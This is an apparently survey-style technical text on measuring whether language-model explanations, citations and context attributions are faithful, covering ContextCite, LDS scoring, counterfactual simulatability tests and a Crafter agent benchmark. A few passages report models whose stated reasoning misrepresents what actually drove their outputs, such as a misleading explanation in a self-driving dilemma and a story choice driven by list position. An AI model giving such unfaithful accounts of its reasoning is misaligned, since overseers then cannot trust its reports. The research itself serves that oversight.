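Citations are a good example. Suppose a search assistant writes that October is very wet in Bergen and cites a weather site. If the site contains that statement, the citation is correct, but the model may have learned about Bergen's weather in training and would have written the same sentence without the site. The site could also cause the sentence without supporting it, if it describes one unusually wet October and the model misreads that as a statement about every October.

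Citation benchmarks test whether the cited source supports the sentence. But a citation faithfully explains why the model wrote the sentence only if the source influenced the model. To test that, the evaluator would have to remove or alter the source, generate the answer again several times, and check whether the claim changes more than it does between answers generated with the original source.

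Even support is difficult to score automatically. Ding and colleagues audited eight automatic scorers on four datasets in which people had labelled whether a source supported a sentence, and checked the results on a fifth, HAGRID. The table shows three of the scorers. The first is an entailment model, trained to classify whether one text follows from another. MiniCheck is built specifically to check claims against documents. Each number is the probability that a supported sentence scores higher than an unsupported one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

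| Dataset | Entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.904 | 0.692 | 0.884 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.852 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.822 | 0.838 | 0.783 |
| ExpertQA | 0.565 | 0.569 | 0.577 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.800 | 0.793 | 0.791 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA but barely better than chance on LFQA. It was also the best on HAGRID, whose answers are long like LFQA's, so answer length can't fully explain the poor result. HAGRID's cited passages are much shorter than LFQA's, which may explain the difference, but Ding and colleagues couldn't isolate the cause. None of the eight scorers was close to the best on all four main datasets.

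A scorer's results on some datasets were a poor guide to its results on another. When Ding and colleagues picked the scorer with the best average on three datasets and applied it to the fourth, it scored on average 0.172 lower than the best available scorer. Claude Opus 4.8, used as a judge, never fell to chance level and ranged from 0.73 to 0.92, but it cost about 100 times as much and gave no usable score for 15% of the items. Ding and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test candidate scorers on human-labelled examples from the dataset they plan to use.

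A high score on the audit's provenance task isn't evidence of causal influence either, despite the task's name. A scorer has to pick the passage that belongs to an answer from a set of candidates. The labels come from the datasets and record which passage is relevant or which question a passage came with. Nobody removed a passage to see whether a model would still have written the answer.

### Faithfulness tests that lose their signal

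The AI developer Anthropic acknowledged a similar gap in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a document about the model's testing: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". "Reasoning" here presumably means the text a model writes while working towards an answer.

Mayne and colleagues quote this statement to illustrate what they call the vanishing signal problem. Many earlier tests look for unfaithfulness by trying to mislead the model or by finding errors in its reasoning. As models improve, they fall for fewer tricks and make fewer errors, so these tests detect less unfaithfulness. An evaluator could mistake a more capable model for a more faithful one.

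Mayne and colleagues think such failures will inevitably disappear, which may be too strong, since in their study Claude Opus 4.5 gave much the same misleading explanation as GPT-5.2 in the self-driving car dilemma. Their metric, normalized simulatability gain, doesn't need the model to make mistakes, and they reached the same overall conclusion with it when they replaced the explanations with the models' reasoning traces. It could therefore be the evaluation that Anthropic lacked, at least for questions with a few fixed answers.

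## Scoring an explanation by the probability of a fixed output

An evaluator can avoid comparing two generated texts by having the model generate only one answer. The evaluator then removes part of the input and computes the probability the model now assigns to that same answer.

An evaluator can score a fixed answer because a language model gives a probability to any text, including texts it would never write. The evaluator feeds in the original answer token by token and records the probability of each token given the input and the tokens before it. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these numbers. Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 when the model has the full input. The product is 0.18. If the evaluator deletes a sentence from the input and the probabilities become 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, the product falls to 0.045, a quarter as much.

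These products become tiny for long texts, so researchers use their logarithms, which are about −1.71 and −3.10 here. A log-probability is never above zero, and it is lower for less probable texts.

The evaluator now has a single number to track, as with a classifier's label, and can run removal tests much as before. The test needs no reference answer or judge model. It also involves no random draw, so the only noise comes from rounding. However, it requires access to the model's probabilities, which providers of closed models often don't give.

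### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, used this idea to identify which parts of a context led a model to write a particular statement. The context is the material that comes with a question, such as retrieved web pages. They call finding these causes contributive attribution. Corroborative attribution instead looks for sources that support the statement, as the citation benchmarks do.

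It works as follows:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Make random versions of the context, each time keeping every source with a probability of one half. In the experiments, 32 versions were enough.
3. For each version, compute the probability p of the original statement. The question and the part of the answer before the statement stay in place.
4. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)). This can take any value, whereas p has to stay between 0 and 1, which a linear model would not respect.
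5. Fit a linear model that predicts the converted number from which sources were present. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and so sets most of them to zero. The weights are the attribution.

ContextCite is close to LIME, with sources in place of words. But it gives all its variants equal weight, so its surrogate has to be accurate even when half of the context is missing.

A linear model with 98 unknown weights would normally need at least 98 observations. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, a question about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences, but 32 runs were enough because two sentences produced most of the effect. If k of d sources matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly with k · log d, so a much longer context needs only a few more runs. The same runs can explain every other statement in the answer. Even so, explaining an answer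 takes about 32 times as much computation as generating it.

### Two scores for an attribution

Suppose a search assistant writes "October is very wet in Bergen" after reading four sentences, and an attribution method scores each sentence. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Source sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | "October is among the wettest months in Bergen." | 7 |
| B | "Bergen lies on the west coast of Norway." | 1 |
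| C | "A funicular runs from the centre up a nearby hill." | 0.5 |
| D | "Showers there can last for days." | 3 |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' first score is the top-k log-probability drop:

drop = log p(text with the full context) − log p(text without the k highest-scoring sources)

With all four sentences, the log-probability of the statement is −12. Without A, it is −20, so the top-1 drop is 8 and the statement is about 3,000 times less probable. For comparison, the evaluator removes a randomly chosen sentence, C, and the log-probability is −12.5, a drop of 0.5. A larger drop is better, so this is comprehensiveness with a log-probability in place of the probability of a label. Long statements have more tokens that can lose probability, so it makes sense to compare drops only between methods that explain the same statements.

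The second measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), tests the scores of all sources, while the drop tests only the top k. The evaluator removes random sets of sources and predicts the effect of each removal by adding up the scores of the sources that remain. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the probabilities the model gives to the text after each removal.

| Removed | Sum of remaining scores | Actual log-probability | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
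|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 11 | −12.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 10 | −14 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 8.5 | −13.5 | 3 | 2 |
| A | 4.5 | −20 | 4 | 4 |
| A and D | 1.5 | −24 | 5 | 5 |

The prediction is right except that the second and third places are swapped. With n removals and a difference d between the two ranks of each, the correlation is

LDS = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

The LDS is 1 when the order is perfect and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Because only the order counts, multiplying all the scores by ten would not change the LDS, but it would make the infidelity score described earlier much worse.

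Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two question-answering datasets and a set of news articles to summarise, with up to 1,000 examples from each. With 32 runs, ContextCite did at least as well as attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning, and leave-one-out, which removes each source in turn. Attention came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. ContextCite's LDS was lower when the sources were single words instead of sentences. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more than sentences do.

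Like other attributions that add up one number per part of the input, the linear model can fail when several sources contain the same information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few random removals and computing the LDS on them, so a user can check a single explanation before trusting it.

Keeping the earlier part of the answer in place can also hide a sentence's source. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." and the context gives only the year of birth. The evaluator may find no source for the second sentence, because the model can work out the age from its own first sentence, which the evaluator never removes.

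### When the model already knows the answer

If the assistant already learned in training that Bergen is rainy, removing sentence A hardly lowers the probability of the statement, so A scores near zero, just like the sentence about the funicular. Cohen-Wang and colleagues noted this themselves. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) measured it by controlling what the model had learned.

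They fine-tuned three models on a collection of cybersecurity texts and wrote a context for each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Each context combined three passages from the training texts with three from texts not used in fine-tuning. They ran four attribution methods, including ContextCite, on the models before and after fine-tuning. The rankings from before and after fine-tuning had an agreement of only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top places.

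Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure, because they think a passage that contributes to the answer should keep its score even if the model also knows its contents. That is debatable, since the fine-tuned model is a different model, and if it no longer needs the passage, a low score correctly reflects the passage's causal effect. Their requirement fits corroborative attribution better than causal attribution.

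Their second result is harder to dismiss. They adapted the methods to separate passages the model had been trained on from those it had not, using only questions that the model could answer without context after fine-tuning but not before. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A user who sees a low score therefore can't tell whether the passage was irrelevant or told the model something it already knew. The sorting rule for ContextCite and one other method even used the model's response without context. Comparing responses with and without context may show that the model knew the answer, but it apparently doesn't show which passages overlap with the model's knowledge.

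Trinh and colleagues also object that the two scores favour methods built on the same kind of removal. AttriBoT, one of the four methods, is a fast approximation of leave-one-out, which is the best possible method for the top-1 drop by definition. ContextCite fits a linear model to random removals, and the LDS then tests how well a linear sum predicts random removals. The results for the model Qwen 3 8B look much as one would expect:

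| Dataset | Top-1 drop, ContextCite | Top-1 drop, AttriBoT | LDS, ContextCite | LDS, AttriBoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 61.66 | 99.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| HotpotQA | 45.20 | 92.24 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 51.86 | 104.86 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

AttriBoT's drops are 1.6 to 2 times as large, but ContextCite has the higher LDS every time. With the other two models, ContextCite sometimes had the larger drop. The circularity is only partial, since scoring can use removals that the method hasn't seen. This is a fair test of what happens when a source is missing, but a poor way to find out which sources carried the knowledge behind the answer.

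Trinh and colleagues instead measure whether the model still answers correctly. One of their measures is the share of the context's benefit that the top-ranked passages provide alone, and another is the share that is lost without them. With Qwen 3 32B, the three passages that the method TracLLM ranked highest provided 100% of the benefit, but deleting them removed only 44% of it, so the other three passages must have contained much of the same information. These measures need questions with a known correct answer, so they have the same limits as classification. They also break Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against using correct answers to test faithfulness, and they can't show which passage misled a model that answered wrongly.

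### Comparing methods that keep different amounts of input

ContextCite removes whole sentences. To evaluate attributions that score every word, *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) adapts the soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which remove only part of the information about each word. Zhao and Shan first treated the next token of the output as the label, but the probability of one token among tens of thousands was too sensitive to small changes. The adapted scores instead measure how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens shift.

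They tested their own and other attribution methods on generative tasks, including TellMeWhy, a set of short stories with questions about why a character did something, and WikiBio, where the model continues a biography from its first two sentences.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a bias in these soft scores. Each word's attribution score sets the probability of keeping that word, so a method that generally gives high scores keeps more of the input. On a set of film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while three gradient-based methods kept about 18 to 21. The random scores had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, better than every real method except Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 words and scored 0.138.

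Huang and Chan solve this by making every method keep the same expected share of the input, which they call π. Suppose one method scores four words at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and another scores them at 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09. Both rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 2.4 words on average and the second keeps 1.64. Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to whatever power makes their average equal π. For π = 0.6, the first method's scores don't change, and taking the square root of the second method's scores makes them identical to the first's. The evaluator repeats this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the resulting curve.

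With this correction, random scores came last in sufficiency on both TellMeWhy and WikiBio, with both models tested. In comprehensiveness, however, five of the eight real methods did worse than random on WikiBio with one of the models. ReAGent, which Zhao and Shan had found consistently more faithful than its rivals, did worse than random on both datasets with both models, though Huang and Chan ran it with settings that needed less compute.

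Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the input. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need a lot of context to do the task or the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

### Replacing words instead of removing them

Controlling the amount of input doesn't make the damaged input any more natural. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, argue that the problem is worse for models that write text by predicting the next token than for models trained to fill gaps, because they have never learned to deal with missing words. They changed the words that an attribution marked as important and counted how many of the resulting sentences were less probable, according to the model, than 99% of the originals. The ranges cover three attribution methods on film-review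 sentences:

| Change to the important words | Gemma fine-tuned for this task | General instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Replace them with a mask symbol | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Have an editor model rewrite them | 0.4–2.0% | 1–11% |

The general model, the kind most people use, was far more sensitive to the damage. The editor is a second language model trained to fill in masked words so that the sentence fits a given label, and it mostly avoided the damage.

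Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh built a test on this editor. The editor rewrites the 10% of words that the attribution ranks highest, to try to change the model's answer. If the answer stays the same, the editor may rewrite 20%, and so on up to 50%. The best attribution is the one that lets the editor change the answer by rewriting the fewest words. For the general model, three different editors ranked the attribution methods similarly, while rankings based on deletion or masking agreed poorly. This consistency is encouraging, but the editors all had the same kind of training and could share the same errors.

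The test has only been tried on classification. It needs another label to aim for, and a paragraph of generated text has no obvious opposite. An evaluator could still let an editor rewrite a source and then measure the log-probability of the fixed text, but this would not measure the effect of missing information, as deletion does. If the editor changes "wettest" to "driest" in sentence A, the probability of "October is very wet in Bergen" will fall because the context now contradicts it.

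For ContextCite the damage is probably milder, because a text with a few sentences missing is usually still grammatical. But removing a sentence can change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Here "he" is Charlie, but without the second sentence "he" is John.

### What a fixed text hides

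All these scores measure how much less probable the old text has become, but not what the model would write instead, so they can overstate or understate how much the output would change.

Suppose the assistant copies the phrase "very wet" from a source. Without that source, it would write "October is a rainy month in Bergen", which means the same. Removing the source could greatly lower the log-probability of the original wording, so the source would look decisive even though it affected only the choice of words.

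The opposite can happen when two answers are close in probability. Suppose the model says "yes" with probability 0.50 and "no" with probability 0.40 when a source is included, and these probabilities are reversed when it is removed. Removing the source lowers the log-probability of "yes" by only 0.22, but it changes the model's most likely answer.

### Regenerating the text and testing for entailment

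If a model doesn't reveal its probabilities, the evaluator has to let it write again. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, did this for biographies. They turned the facts in WikiBio's tables into separate sentences and asked a model to write a biography from them. An explanation selects the prompt sentences that supposedly led to one sentence of the biography. To test it, the evaluator takes four steps:

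1. Have the model write a new biography from the selected sentences alone.
2. Have it write another from the remaining sentences.
3. Use an entailment model to estimate whether each new text implies the original sentence.
4. Subtract the second result from the first.

The first result is the sufficiency and should be high. The second is the comprehensiveness and should be low, which reverses the convention described earlier. Rezaee and colleagues call the difference between the two the faithfulness gap. A paraphrase can now count as the same statement, and the model can write something else.

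The paper's own explanation method, ESCI, is designed for closed models. It trains a small energy-based surrogate network on prompts and responses collected from the model to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that match a given output sentence. Training took 20,000 queries to the model, but explaining a prompt afterwards takes none. LIME needed 1,000 queries per prompt, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total for more than 20 prompts.

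With Llama-3.1-8B writing the biographies, ESCI's sufficiency was 0.620 and its comprehensiveness 0.512, a gap of 0.108. With Gemma-2-9B, the gap was 0.228. Randomly selected sentences had gaps of −0.244 and −0.283. Llama's explanations of its own output had a gap of 0.066, but Gemma's had a gap of 0.289, the highest of all the methods that work without access to the model's internals. Rezaee and colleagues' statement that ESCI's gaps exceed those of the models' self-explanations is therefore true only for Llama.

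The comparison with random selection makes every method look better than it is, because the random selections were deliberately sparse. A biography written from a few random facts will lack most of the original content, while one written from all the other facts will contain nearly everything. This is much the same bias that Huang and Chan found in the soft scores, and nothing corrects for it here.

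The comprehensiveness of 0.512 also looks high for texts written without the supposedly decisive sentences. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to models producing plausible text from memory, which is the prior-knowledge problem again. The scoring rule may contribute too. An entailment model normally chooses between "entails", "contradicts" and "neutral", but they dropped "neutral" and divided the probability between the other two. A new biography could therefore score high without mentioning the fact. If the model gave 1% to "entails", 0.5% to "contradicts" and 98.5% to "neutral", the score would be 0.01 / 0.015 ≈ 0.67.

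Rezaee and colleagues also computed the gap in two other ways, using the similarity of the closest sentence and the log-probability of the original sentence. The results for Llama differ greatly:

| Explanation | Entailment | Sentence similarity | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, without access to probabilities | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
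| Llama's self-explanation | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as the gold standard, partly because log-probabilities favour methods that were built on them. That can't explain the largest difference in the table, which is for matching words, a method that picks the facts that share words with the sentence and uses no probabilities. Its gap is 0.725 by log-probability and only 0.060 by entailment. One reason must be that log-probability depends on exact wording, and a model that writes a biography from a list of facts copies much of their wording.

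On this task, however, the model may really have copied from the prompt. Rezaee and colleagues use word matching as an approximate right answer for these biographies. If word matching is even roughly right, an entailment test that ranks it below ESCI fails to capture part of what makes an explanation correct. An evaluator who uses entailment should at least keep the "neutral" class and regenerate the biography several times from the full prompt as a baseline. A sufficiency of 0.620 would be nearly perfect if biographies written from all the facts scored only 0.65.

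## Scoring an explanation by the statements it predicts in new outputs

A reader can rarely use a prose explanation to predict the exact wording of a model's next output, but may be able to predict some of its content. Suppose a model explains that it summarises film reviews by giving the film's main strength and main weakness. A reader can then expect the summary of a different review to mention both. An evaluator can check for those two statements without judging whether an entire predicted summary matches the actual one.

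*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea by extending the counterfactual test that Chen and colleagues used for yes/no questions to tasks in which the model writes free text. The explanation only has to narrow the range of possible outputs, for instance from all possible summaries of an article about the 2024 Olympics to those that mention the opening ceremony.

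### The test step by step

Suppose a model has summarised an article about a collapsed bridge and gives this explanation: "The summary should state the main event and its date, give the cause, quote a witness and say what happens next." The test has five steps:

1. A language model writes new articles to which the explanation should apply, such as one about a ferry running aground.
2. A language model splits the explanation into atomic units, which are pieces small enough to check one at a time.
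3. An annotator checks whether each unit appears in the new article. If all of them do, the article counts as simulatable. Otherwise the evaluator discards it.
4. The original model summarises the new article, using the same prompt as before.
5. An annotator checks whether each unit appears in the new summary.

Say the new summary is "A ferry ran aground off Stavanger on Tuesday after its engine failed. Repairs will take a week."

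| Unit | In the new article? | In the new summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Main event | yes | yes |
| Date | yes | yes |
| Cause | yes | yes |
| Quote from a witness | yes | no |
| What happens next | yes | yes |

The article is simulatable because it contains all five units. The summary contains four of them, so the precision is 4/5 = 0.8. In general,

precision = (number of the explanation's units found in the new output) / (number of units in the explanation)

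The second score is generality, the variety of the new inputs, which Chen and colleagues also measured:

generality = 1 − (average similarity between pairs of simulatable inputs)

Limpijankit and colleagues use cosine similarity, which converts texts to lists of numbers and compares those lists. If an explanation has three simulatable articles and the similarities between each pair are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, its generality is 0.5. The final figures are averages over all explanations.

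The paper also defines precision more strictly, so that an output either belongs to the set the reader expected or doesn't. The ferry summary would then score 0, because it lacks the quote that a reader who believed the explanation would expect. Counting units gives partial credit, so a precision of 0.8 doesn't mean the reader was right about 80% of the summaries. If every summary lacked exactly one of five units, precision would be 0.8 even though the reader was wrong about every summary.

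Discarding articles that lack a unit avoids penalizing the model unfairly, since a summary can't quote a witness whom the article doesn't quote. But the rule also wastes data, because the evaluator could still have checked the other four units if the ferry article had quoted no witness.

### News summaries and medical advice

Limpijankit and colleagues tried the test on summarising news articles from CNN/DailyMail and on answering health questions that patients had sent to a Taiwanese website. Half of the explanations were chain-of-thought, which the model writes before its output, and half were post-hoc, which it writes afterwards.

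The medical task needs a different way of counting. In the summarization task, the same unit ("the date") should appear in both the article and the output, but a medical explanation connects details about the patient, such as months of sneezing, with recommendations, such as rinsing the nose with salt water. The patient details determine whether a new question is simulatable, and the annotator looks for the recommendations in the new answer. The language model that splits the explanation into units therefore also has to sort them into these two groups.

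In the main experiment, GPT-4 Turbo did everything except the annotation. For each task and type of explanation, it wrote 15 explanations, each with three new inputs. Two groups of three students, one group per task, then checked the units.

| Task | Explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | chain-of-thought | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | post-hoc | 0.49 | 0.89 |
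| Medical advice | chain-of-thought | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | post-hoc | 0.26 | 0.59 |

The earlier steps also went much better for news than for medicine. The annotators found 74 of 76 new articles simulatable, but only 52 of 90 new medical questions. GPT-4 Turbo split 96% of the news explanations correctly and 57% of the medical ones. In the 13 medical explanations it split incorrectly, it missed a detail in 8, extracted something wrongly in 4, and did both in 1. For example, it listed "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom, though the explanation offered it as a possible cause.

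To find out whether a model could replace the students, Limpijankit and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo annotate the same material. On news, its average agreement with the students (a kappa of 0.61) was slightly higher than the students' agreement with each other (0.54). On medical advice it was slightly lower (0.65 against 0.74). They then used GPT-4 Turbo as the annotator in a larger test of three models, with 50 explanations per task and five new inputs for each. The table shows precision:

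| Task and explanation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, chain-of-thought | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| News, post-hoc | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Medical, chain-of-thought | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Medical, post-hoc | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

All three models did better on news than on medical advice, as in the first experiment. Generality was about 0.6 to 0.7 for news and 0.2 for medical advice. On news, chain-of-thought explanations scored higher than post-hoc explanations for all three models, whereas post-hoc explanations had scored higher with the student annotators. The earlier difference may have been due to chance, because each figure in the first experiment was based on only 15 explanations.

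The medical scores come from a selected sample. Only 24 to 36 of the 50 medical explanations per model contributed to the results, compared with 43 to 48 for news, presumably because the others had no simulatable questions. An explanation that lists many details about a patient is more likely to be excluded, since a new question has to contain all of them.

### What the sanity check shows

Limpijankit and colleagues also included the original explanation in the prompt for the new outputs, and precision rose to 1.00. They conclude that the medical scores were low because the model's behavior did not match its explanations, not because of the test.

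The check shows that annotators can find the units when the model deliberately includes them, but not that the test would give a bad explanation a low score. Chen and colleagues checked this for yes/no questions by making a model defend the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell sharply. A similar check here would score the explanation of one article's summary on new articles written for a different explanation, using only articles that contain all the units in the explanation being scored. If the wrong explanation also scored about 0.8, the test would not be measuring anything specific to the right one.

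This is a reasonable concern because GPT-4 Turbo had so many roles. Its instructions were to write new articles whose summaries it could "confidently guess" from the explanation. An article written to fit "main event, date, cause, quote, next steps" will probably make those elements prominent, and almost any competent summary would then include them. Real newspaper articles that happen to contain the same elements would be a harder test.

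GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new articles and judged the results in the larger test. This doesn't seem to have favoured models from its own family, at least on news, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than GPT-4.

The annotation was lenient too. In one worked example in the instructions for GPT-4 Turbo, the unit "aggregated statistics" counts as present because the summary says that six patients received transplants. In another, "persistent nasal discharge and frequent sneezing" counts as present in a question that mentions only a constantly dripping nose. Students and the model can agree closely on such cases while both counting units as present on very little evidence.

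### Vague explanations

An uninformative explanation can score well on both generality and precision, the two qualities that Limpijankit and colleagues say a good explanation should balance. For example, "include the key event" fits almost any news article, so its generality is high, and almost any summary includes the key event, so its precision is also high.

The prompt for news explanations also told the model to mention only abstract themes and warned of a heavy penalty for being too specific. This makes sense because an explanation that named the people in one article would be useless for predicting the summary of another, but it also pushes the model towards advice that would suit any summariser. The prompt asked for "the essential elements that the summary should include". An answer to that describes a good summary, but may not describe how the model chose what to put in this one.

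Precision also ignores everything that the explanation doesn't mention. Because every unit of the explanation must appear in the new article, a model that copied the whole article as its summary would always have a precision of 1. Longer summaries therefore have an advantage, which could account for some of the differences between the three models. A better test would also include statements that the explanation implies the model will leave out. For example, "I mention the cause but not the people involved" is more informative than "I mention the cause" because it can be wrong in more ways.

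### The missing baseline

Like Chen and colleagues' test, the main experiments lack a baseline from a predictor who hasn't seen the explanation. Suppose someone who reads only the ferry article expects the summary to give the event, the date, the cause and what happens next. That person already predicts the four statements that gave the explanation its score of 0.8, so the explanation adds only a false expectation, the quote. Normalized simulatability gain, the correction that Mayne and colleagues used for yes/no questions, would be zero or negative.

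A baseline is harder to set up for free text, because a predictor without the explanation doesn't know which statements to consider. One solution is to give the predictor a list that mixes the explanation's units with decoys, which are other elements of the new article, such as the ferry's age or its captain's name. The predictor marks the items it expects in the summary, first without the explanation and then with it. The gain is the improvement in the share of correct marks. This design also penalises copying out the whole article, since the summary would then include decoys that the predictor didn't expect.

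Karvonen and colleagues did include a baseline in their test on open-ended prompts, where the predictor only has to say whether an edit to the prompt would change one feature of the output. To find the correct answer, the researchers sampled 30 responses to each version of the prompt. They counted the feature as changed if its frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points and as unchanged if it moved by at most 15, and left out the cases in between. Repeated sampling also accounts for the noise floor, unlike a single new output per article.

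One of their examples shows how an explanation can fail such a test. Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first in the list, the model chose it in 30 of 30 responses, and it mentioned in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. A reader would expect the same choice wherever the show stood in the list, but the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses when it was last.

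Across the whole test, self-explanations from two untrained models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, gave no improvement over reading the conversation alone for any of the five predictors, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The result doesn't transfer directly to news summaries, because Karvonen and colleagues deliberately looked for unexpected behaviour, which is probably harder for a model to explain. They suggest that a similar difference may also be why Mayne and colleagues found clear gains on tables of patient and customer data. Still, the result from Karvonen and colleagues shows that a plausible explanation of an open-ended output can fail to help a reader who already has the output.

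The choice of predictor also matters, as it did in Mayne and colleagues' study. On yes/no questions, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found gains about twice as large with a weaker judge as with a stronger one.

### Did the medical explanations fail, or did the test?

Limpijankit and colleagues attribute the low medical precision to the models, citing the sanity check, but they also describe their framework as less suited to medical advice. They suggest that models may explain tasks that depend on a skill, such as summarising, better than tasks that depend on knowledge.

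Several problems with the test could lower the medical scores by themselves. First, the splitting was wrong for 43% of the explanations. A missed recommendation can't count toward the score, and a wrongly extracted one may be impossible to find in the new answer.

New details in a question can also change the right advice. In the paper's example, the model might tell someone who gets chest pain during exercise to warm up properly and exercise less hard. If the person adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might tell them to stop taking it. The second question counts as simulatable because it contains every patient detail from the first, but the explanation contains no claim that the advice would stay the same whatever else the patient said. This is less of a problem for news articles, because "main event" can refer to something different in each article.

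The prompts may have lowered the scores for chain-of-thought explanations in particular. They required an explanation with several next steps, followed by a concise suggestion. If the explanation lists five steps and the suggestion includes only three, precision can't exceed 0.6 even on the original question. With post-hoc explanations, the model writes the suggestion first and then explains it, so the two should share more steps. This could explain why all three models scored higher with post-hoc explanations, though other causes are possible.

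Finally, nobody measured how much the medical answers vary between runs of the same question. If only 60% of the recommendations reappeared on a second run, a precision of 0.59 would be about as high as any explanation could reach. The sanity check can't measure this variation because it gives the model its old explanation, which removes most of it. The evaluator could split the explanation, run the original question several more times without the explanation, and score those answers. That score would be the ceiling for new questions.

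The comparison between the two tasks is also unfair in the other direction. Predicting "rinse the nose with salt water" takes more information than predicting "mention the key event". Suppose a predictor without an explanation would get 80% of the news units right but only 20% of the medical ones. An explanation that raised accuracy on news to 85% would remove a quarter of the errors, since 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. One that raised accuracy on medical advice to 55% would remove 0.35 / 0.80 ≈ 44% of them. These baselines are invented, but they show that the medical explanations could be more useful despite their lower precision.

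The experiment can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the explanations' specificity, because the prompts asked for abstract explanations of summaries and detailed explanations of medical advice. An evaluator could separate the two by also collecting detailed explanations of summaries and abstract explanations of medical advice. Without these, the results are weak evidence that models explain summarising better than they explain medical advice.

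### Explanations of agents in a game

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) also tests what an explanation implies, but in a setting where the result is easy to score. Its benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, uses Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The model being explained is a policy that picks one action from a fixed list in each state of the game. A language model studies the policy and writes the explanation as free text.

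There are three policies, which Kim and colleagues trained with different rewards. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one receives a penalty for attacking monsters. Two of them may take the same action in the same state for different reasons, so an explanation based on general knowledge of the game can sound right and still describe the wrong policy. Each of the 41 scenarios consists of a policy, a state and a question:

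- 10 ask why the policy did something, such as making a pickaxe instead of a sword.
- 11 ask what it would do if something were different, such as having an empty inventory.
- 10 ask when it would do something, such as sleep.
- 10 ask about its plans.

To score an explanation, a language model (the evaluator) reads it together with the game state and the question. It then writes five hypotheses, each with a claim from the explanation, an edit to the game state and the action to expect after the edit if the claim is true. For instance, if the explanation is that the policy is collecting wood because it has none, the evaluator might add six pieces of wood to the inventory and predict the policy will walk away from the tree. The benchmark makes each edit, runs the policy and compares its action with the predicted one. Simulation accuracy is the share of the five predictions that come true.

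Unlike the annotators of news summaries, the evaluator doesn't judge whether a prediction was right, because each prediction is checked against the policy's actual action. But the evaluator still chooses the tests, and it has to predict one exact action. An accurate explanation of what a policy will avoid may therefore score badly, because "it won't attack" leaves many actions possible.

Kim and colleagues designed the benchmark alongside their own explanation method, FAX. It drafts an explanation, splits the draft into claims and tests them by editing the game state or searching for changes that alter the action. It then removes or rewrites the claims that fail. The table compares it with four alternatives under two evaluators:

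| Explanation method | Accuracy, Qwen3-32B as evaluator | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B as evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Language model with free use of tools | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| FAX without the testing of claims | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.28 |

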